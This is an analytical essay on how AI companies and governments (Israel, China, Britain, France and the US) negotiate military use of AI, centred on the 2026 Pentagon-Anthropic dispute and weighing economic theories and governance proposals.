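In October 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on leaked documents indicating that Google and Amazon are not allowed to suspend or restrict the Israeli government's use of their services, including use by the military and security agencies, even if it breaks the companies' normal terms. They also reported that a company that withdrew could face financial penalties. Microsoft had also bid, and some of the journalists' sources thought it lost partly because it rejected some of these demands.

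Google signed the Nimbus contract three years after leaving Project Maven. It has said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work and that customers must follow its policies. Outsiders cannot tell whether those policies give Google the right to stop a use, because they have not seen the full contract. If the leaked terms are accurate, Google could object to a use like Unit 8200's but could not cut off services in response, as Microsoft did.

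The Nimbus terms resemble those the US government later demanded through Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause and Trump's June 2026 rule against suppliers disabling models. Israel negotiated its terms while Joe Biden was president, without any quarrel about "woke" companies. A military that depends on outside suppliers' software has good reason to want such terms under any government.

### Military-civil fusion in China

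Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of having companies, universities and the armed forces share technology, staff and facilities. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy, and in 2017 he took charge of a new commission to oversee it. His need for a commission suggests that private companies were not already supplying the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as he wished, although American politicians sometimes describe the policy as if it had turned every Chinese company into a branch of the PLA.

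The Chinese state has much stronger powers over companies than the other three governments do. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. China has controlled exports of some algorithms since 2020, which gave it a say in the sale of TikTok. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, had restricted some employees' travel.

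Procurement notices show that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models. A March 2025 notice from Anhui province was for a cyber range, a network for practising attacks and defence, that could "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. About a dozen tenders from PLA-linked organisations mentioned DeepSeek in 2025, according to Taiwan News, citing Reuters. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found that some PLA experts hoped to build DeepSeek's models into the whole chain from surveillance to command, but some military institutions doubted their usefulness.

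A tender records what a buyer wants. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports that Reuters could not verify all the notices or establish whether all the products had been built. The Jerusalem Post, which carried the same investigation, cautioned that a patent does not necessarily mean a working system exists.

None of these documents shows that DeepSeek itself took part. Anyone can download its models, so a military contractor can build on them without telling the company, as Chinese military researchers once did with Meta's Llama. The US State Department claims that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. American intelligence may have evidence for this, but the tenders cannot prove that DeepSeek helped willingly. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

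### Where Chinese companies and the party differ

Much of the PLA's AI comes from companies few people have heard of. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026), a repost from The Diplomat, describes a 266-person firm in Shanxi that the PLA banned from bidding for a year because it had submitted false documents. The firm evidently wanted the army's money enough to lie for it, whatever else it believes in.

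DeepSeek's interests seem to have conflicted with the Chinese government's over chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's processors, and that it went back to Nvidia's for training after persistent technical failures. Such a conflict is plausible, because the government wants Chinese companies to stop needing American hardware, while a lab wants whatever hardware produces the best model. Reuters reported that even the PLA was still looking for Nvidia chips.

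Chinese companies with foreign customers have another reason to keep some distance from the military. In June 2026 the US Department of Defense (2026) published a new notice naming "Chinese military companies", a label that can make a company lose business abroad. Hesai, a sensor maker, went to an American court to have the label removed. Its denials of military ties are self-interested, but they show that it would rather sell to foreigners than be known as a military supplier.

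These conflicts are about money, hardware and reputation. No Chinese lab is known to have publicly refused a military use on principle. The labs may have no objection, or they may be afraid to object after what happened to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. In 2020 he criticised financial regulators in a speech, and within days the authorities stopped his company Ant Group's stock market flotation, which would have been the largest ever.

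### Pressure, refusal and evidence

| | Britain | France | Israel | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State's means of pressure | The institute's expertise and access to the British market | Military orders and, in a crisis, requisition law | Contract penalties and the option of moving to another cloud | Intelligence law, export controls, travel limits and control of flotations |
| Company's ability to refuse | High, since testing is voluntary | Unknown | Microsoft could withdraw services; Google and Amazon reportedly gave up that right | Very low in public, though delay may be possible |
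| What outsiders can verify | Memoranda, published tests and parliamentary reports | That the agreement exists, how long it lasts and who may use it | Microsoft's statements and leaked documents | Tenders and patents, but rarely whether a system works or a lab agreed to help |

The outcomes don't closely match how much pressure each state can apply. Britain can apply the least, and its institute has good relations with the labs, largely because it asks only to examine their models. It has no say over how those models behave on a battlefield. Israel asked its suppliers for much more and met the same objection to mass surveillance that Anthropic raised with the Pentagon.

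American politics explains how the Anthropic dispute unfolded better than why it arose. Microsoft's disagreement with the Israeli military began in a different country, concerned a different kind of product, and involved no presidential posts. None of the British, French or Israeli cases included an attempt to ruin a supplier's other business, as the Anthropic dispute did. China's treatment of Ant Group comes closer, although Jack Ma had been arguing about banking rules and Ant was not a military supplier.

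France is the least certain comparison because its agreement with Mistral is recent, and the absence of known disputes so far is weak evidence that the two sides will keep agreeing. Anthropic had worked on the Pentagon's classified networks for about a year before outsiders heard of a serious argument over terms. Mistral's framework runs until late 2028, and a question about autonomous weapons would most likely arise in its research with the ministry on robots and embedded systems.

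## Why closeness has not produced shared goals: the explanations tested

American politics cannot be the whole explanation for these disputes, since Microsoft also fell out with the Israeli military over surveillance. Research in economics and political science on disputes between buyers and suppliers, and within governments, suggests four other explanations: contracts that cannot cover every case, facts that one side cannot see, agencies that want different things, and a company's ability to do without its customer. Each leads to a prediction, but the test is rough because only a handful of disputes are public and most of the detail comes from the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

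### Contracts that leave cases open

No contract can list everything that might happen, so someone has to decide the cases it does not mention. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in 1986, and Hart and John Moore, in 1990, analyzed the effects of this power, which they called "residual rights of control". It normally belongs to whoever owns the asset. Suppose a car maker suddenly needs extra parts, and its contract with a factory does not mention night work. The factory's owner can refuse to run the factory at night, or demand a very high price for doing so. A car maker that expects this will be reluctant to design its cars around that factory's parts.

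Control of Claude Gov is split. The Pentagon has the copy on its network, while Anthropic owns the underlying model, writes the usage policy and trains the next version. If the economists are right, the two sides should argue mostly about situations that have not arisen yet, and do so when they renegotiate.

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic's two limits had stopped an actual mission. They argued instead about a hypothetical missile attack. The limits had been the status quo for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and became a problem when the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform and needed new terms. Contract terms also mattered in Israel's case. The Nimbus contract reportedly took away Google's and Amazon's right to suspend services, while Microsoft, which was not part of the contract, could cut off services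 to the Israeli military.

The theory is a poor explanation for Google's departure from Project Maven. Google's employees objected to building software to analyse drone footage, which the contract plainly covered.

It also assumes that whoever values a decision more can buy control of it. The court's account of three months of emails between Amodei and Michael mentions no offer of money from either side. Anthropic apparently did not see the limits as something to sell.

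### What each side cannot see

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained why good used cars are hard to sell. Only the seller knows whether the car is reliable, so the buyer offers a price that suits a bad car, and owners of good ones keep them. Insurers have a related problem, because they cannot watch how carefully their customers drive. Labs and agencies have both problems. Anthropic knows much more than the Pentagon about how it trained Claude, and the Pentagon knows what it asks Claude to do on networks that Anthropic cannot see. If these information gaps are why labs and agencies don't share goals, showing the other side what it wants to know should help.

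Agencies can sometimes use a lab's work without trusting the lab if they can check the work. An engineer can check a flaw that Mythos reports, and agencies were keen to use Mythos while the Pentagon still called its maker, Anthropic, a risk. When nobody can check, one side has to ask for trust. Government lawyers cited one of Michael's January emails as a sign that the Pentagon had begun to doubt Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that Michael was asking for trust in the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases", and had not questioned Anthropic's trustworthiness.

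But more information did not end the main dispute. Once Anthropic had shown that it could not access a deployed model, the government's lawyers argued instead that it might tamper with a future version. Judge Lin observed that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could try to hide something in an update. The Pentagon has lived with that risk for decades, so the risk does not explain why its trust in one supplier collapsed in February 2026. Amodei and Michael also seem to have understood each other's positions well by January, but they still disagreed.

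### Agencies with different jobs

Graham Allison argued in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, that government policy often results from bargaining among officials with different responsibilities. On this view, we would expect each agency to treat a lab according to what the agency needs from it.

Federal agencies took different positions on Anthropic during much of 2026. The Commerce Department said it trusted the company while the Pentagon did not. By mid-April, according to press reports that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited, NASA had begun deploying Mythos. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, was preparing rules that would let other agencies deploy it too. The court even found "two separate courses of action" earlier in the year. Michael was still exchanging drafts with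 Amodei while Hegseth was threatening the company and then announcing its punishment.

The week after Trump's order of 27 February is harder to explain this way. Instructions circulated in the State Department to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders. None of these agencies had been part of the dispute, and some presumably had good uses for Claude. Agencies seem to follow their own interests mainly when the president lets them.

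Divisions within the government explain how it could blacklist Anthropic in March and court it in April, but they explain little about what the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over. Even the NSA, which had better relations with the labs, reportedly asked them to stop encryption research that the labs wanted to continue.

### Living without the customer

In John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, what each side can get depends on what it would have if talks failed. A lab that hardly needs the Pentagon should therefore hold out for its own terms, and the Pentagon should concede less once it has other suppliers.

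Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its October 2026 prospectus, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. At that rate, annual revenue would be $32.6 billion, and $100 million is about 0.3 per cent of that.

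The agreement had mattered more when the Pentagon awarded it. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $4 billion at the time and had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, its revenue was $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

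| Period | Anthropic's revenue, as a yearly rate | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded the agreement | $4 billion | 2.5% |
| January 2026, during the negotiation | Over $9 billion | About 1.1% |
| First half of 2026 | $32.6 billion | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.15% |

These figures are upper limits, because a month after the award the Pentagon had obligated only about $2 million of the $200 million. Its spending gave it almost no power over Anthropic. That fits the company's refusal to give way and its repeated offers to help the Pentagon stop using Claude.

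The calculation leaves out most of what Anthropic could lose. It does not count what the Pentagon and its contractors spent on Claude through companies such as Palantir. More importantly, the government could damage Anthropic's sales to everyone else. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the agreement's yearly ceiling. Nolan reported that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three sell to the Pentagon, so the instruction in Hegseth's post to stop doing business with Anthropic applied to them.

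Customers frightened by the government's hostility could also have left quickly. Customers who pay by usage supplied 80 per cent of first-half revenue, and much of the company's revenue carries no long-term commitment, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Anthropic's own commitments are much longer. By November it had promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion of that due within a year, ABC News reported. Anthropic could not meet these bills without the customers the Pentagon might scare away, though it could manage without the Pentagon's own business.

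The Pentagon turned out to need Anthropic less than its officials had feared in February. By June the Pentagon said it had moved most of its AI work to other models, and Hegseth boasted of having "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever", according to Fortune.

Being able to refuse does not explain why a company refuses, though. Google could easily do without the Pentagon's money both when it left Project Maven in 2018 and when it signed with the Pentagon in 2026.

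### Values and party politics

People at labs and agencies may want different things, or party loyalty may divide them. If their values differ, a lab should object to the same uses whichever party is in power. If party loyalty is the problem, the government should treat its political allies better than opponents who ask for the same terms.

Anthropic's limits seem to reflect its values. It already restricted what government customers could do with Claude in 2024, under President Biden. Its legal structure also gives it reasons to consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Trustees with no financial stake in the company are to elect most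 of the board.

The company also had a more practical reason to keep the limits. Nolan noted that it had warned in its prospectus that employees who joined for the safety mission might leave if they came to think the company was not living up to it. Giving up the limits would therefore also have cost the company money, quite possibly more than $100 million a year.

None of this dictates a particular red line. OpenAI's main business is also a public benefit corporation, and it accepted "all lawful purposes".

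Party politics is easiest to see in the government's punishment of Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "effective altruism", a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many followers in AI safety. He promised to replace Claude with "a better and more patriotic service". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei wrote in an internal post, which the press later published, that Anthropic was treated this way because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation, and had kept to its red lines. Amodei was not a neutral judge, but Hegseth's own words also suggest a political motive.

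Politics does not explain the original demand. Hegseth wanted every lab to accept "any lawful use," including xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024.

### Why OpenAI got a contract

OpenAI is the best comparison, because it announced limits that sounded like Anthropic's and got a contract from the same department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

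Some of the explanations don't account for the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon. OpenAI's models are as hard to inspect as Anthropic's, and OpenAI planned to keep more control over them in use, so a Pentagon worried about hidden information should have been warier of OpenAI. Money doesn't explain the difference, because neither company needed it. Differences between agencies don't either, because both companies were dealing with the Pentagon.

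The two companies did differ on who would decide new cases. OpenAI mostly tied its limits to existing law and policy, which leaves the Pentagon to interpret them in unexpected cases. Anthropic wanted two limits that would hold even where the law allowed the use. Grossman, Hart and Moore would have considered this the important difference.

OpenAI did keep some control, however. The surveillance clause it added on 2 March covers data that agencies can legally buy, and its safeguards could in practice block a request that the contract allows. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. The Pentagon seems to have given OpenAI some real authority while keeping nearly all the formal authority.

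This makes sense for a department negotiating with several labs at once. Other labs could cite a written exception to "all lawful uses" when negotiating their own terms, but a software filter sets no such precedent.

Politics could also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic fared differently. OpenAI had been closer to the White House on regulation, while Anthropic had opposed the administration on state laws and chip exports. Anthropic had also argued its case in public for weeks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California thought this publicity mattered most, and found it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic once they had punished it. If so, the contract's wording was no longer the main obstacle by early March.

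The most likely reading is that each explanation accounts for a different part of the dispute. The argument over who decides explains why the negotiations broke down, while politics and anger at Anthropic's public statements explain why the Pentagon did not just end the contract and buy from someone else. One comparison cannot prove this, especially since the Pentagon badly needed a replacement for Claude by 27 February and may have offered OpenAI terms it would have refused a month earlier.

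### Leaving it to the government

Proposals for preventing another such dispute differ mainly in who would make the decisions. The simplest is to let the government use a model for anything the law permits. The America First Policy Institute, the think tank that backed the Pentagon in court, believes that companies should not be able to "dictate the terms of war", according to *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O’Neill, 2026). The institute makes a better point in its brief, as summarised by Thayer, that a supplier's power to withhold or alter an important product is a risk even if the supplier means no harm.

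This would settle who decides without bringing anyone's goals closer. Anthropic would have disliked mass surveillance just as much after signing the Pentagon's terms. The best objection is Amodei's point that the law has not caught up with AI. Defenders can reply that voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. That is a good answer for decisions voters hear about, but they rarely hear what the military does with a model on a classified network. Nine months after the strike on the school at Minab, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

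Hart and Moore's work suggests that a supplier with no say over its product has less reason to put effort into a special version for a customer. Labs may therefore be holding back effort on versions for security agencies, but there is no visible sign of this yet, since eight companies accepted lawful-use terms in May.

### Limits written by Congress

If Congress banned a use of AI, "all lawful uses" would no longer include it. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would put versions of both of Anthropic's limits into law and keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. An older bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

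A law would apply to every supplier equally, which would give Michael the interchangeable models he wants. It would also address the complaint that nobody elected the AI companies. It might reduce the disagreement a little, because agencies would stop asking labs for the uses that labs most dislike. But it would mainly move the decision from the Pentagon to Congress.

Laws have gaps, as contracts do. Someone, usually a government lawyer in the case of classified work, would have to decide how many people an agency can watch before the surveillance counts as "mass". Supporters of legislation can reply that Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than six decades, and could use it to close gaps as they appear and to require the Pentagon to report sensitive uses to the committees that already receive its classified information.

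I find this the most convincing of the four proposals in principle, but I am much less sure it will happen. In late April Congress was far from agreeing on limits, and Trump would have to sign a bill restricting his own Pentagon unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override his veto.

### Limits set by suppliers

Labs could also keep setting limits themselves. They know better than anyone how their models fail, and they can act much faster than Congress.

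The labs are not very good at enforcing their limits. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies, Nolan reported. It can see even less of how its models are used on a classified network.

Other suppliers are a bigger problem, because the government can go to another lab when one refuses a use. The refusal then changes who does the work but may not prevent it. The Pentagon's rapid move away from Claude shows how briefly a refusal might delay the work. Labs could avoid this by all refusing the same things, as employees of Google and OpenAI urged in their open letter. But competitors that agree on terms of sale may break antitrust law, and each would gain by being the first to give in. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms before Anthropic's deadline.

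A better defence of suppliers' limits is that they make disagreements public. Few people outside the Pentagon would have heard of "all lawful uses" if Anthropic had quietly signed. Publicity does not align goals, but Congress needs to know about a question before it can legislate on it.

### A partnership or a national project

The most ambitious idea is to put the labs and the government into one organisation. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would have some form of project to build superhuman AI. He thought the labs and cloud companies might join it more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts, and he did not expect the government to literally nationalise them. He thought the most important researchers would move to a secure site.

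Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, and parts of it look accurate so far. By late 2026, labs were reporting unreleased discoveries to the NSA, and the agency was considering security clearances for some of their research. But he expected the stakes to bring the labs and the government together, and the government instead spent much of 2026 trying to drive one of the leading labs out of federal work.

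In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a US-led public-private partnership that would include allies, begin with a pilot project and eventually absorb other frontier projects. Countries and companies would join to get access to advanced chips. Belfield thought this could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by large companies or a single state. Allies might reasonably doubt how much would be shared with them, since the White House asked labs in September to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had seen them.

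Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, assessed a purely American project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI development. They rated the risk of misuse by malicious outsiders as low, because one project would be easier to guard than several companies. They rated the risks of war, losing control of the AI and a lasting authoritarian regime as high. These ratings are judgements, but the last risk is an obvious worry about any plan that gives a single government all the best models.

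It would also be extremely expensive. Anthropic alone was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026).

A national project would let the government decide more than any contract could, because it would own the models, but ownership would not change what the researchers believed. The Manhattan Project brought scientists far closer to the military than any AI lab is now. Joseph Rotblat still left in 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, and in July 1945 Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. The project succeeded anyway, and a supporter of a national AI project could fairly argue that a government needs its scientists' work more than their agreement. But AI researchers have many more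 places to go than physicists did in 1945, and a project that lost too many of them would fall behind.

A much narrower partnership could start with AI security, which both sides already want. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. It ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance and joint public-private work on AI security sixth. Gekker and colleagues disclosed that three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to labs and governments and could profit from the recommendations. The reasoning is still sound, because labs can't easily fend off a foreign intelligence service alone and no American agency wants such a service to steal a frontier model.

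The experts also wanted better vetting of staff who handle sensitive AI. Labs might accept that to keep out spies, but the NSA's reported proposals on cryptography show how an agency could also use its control over clearances to decide who does the research.
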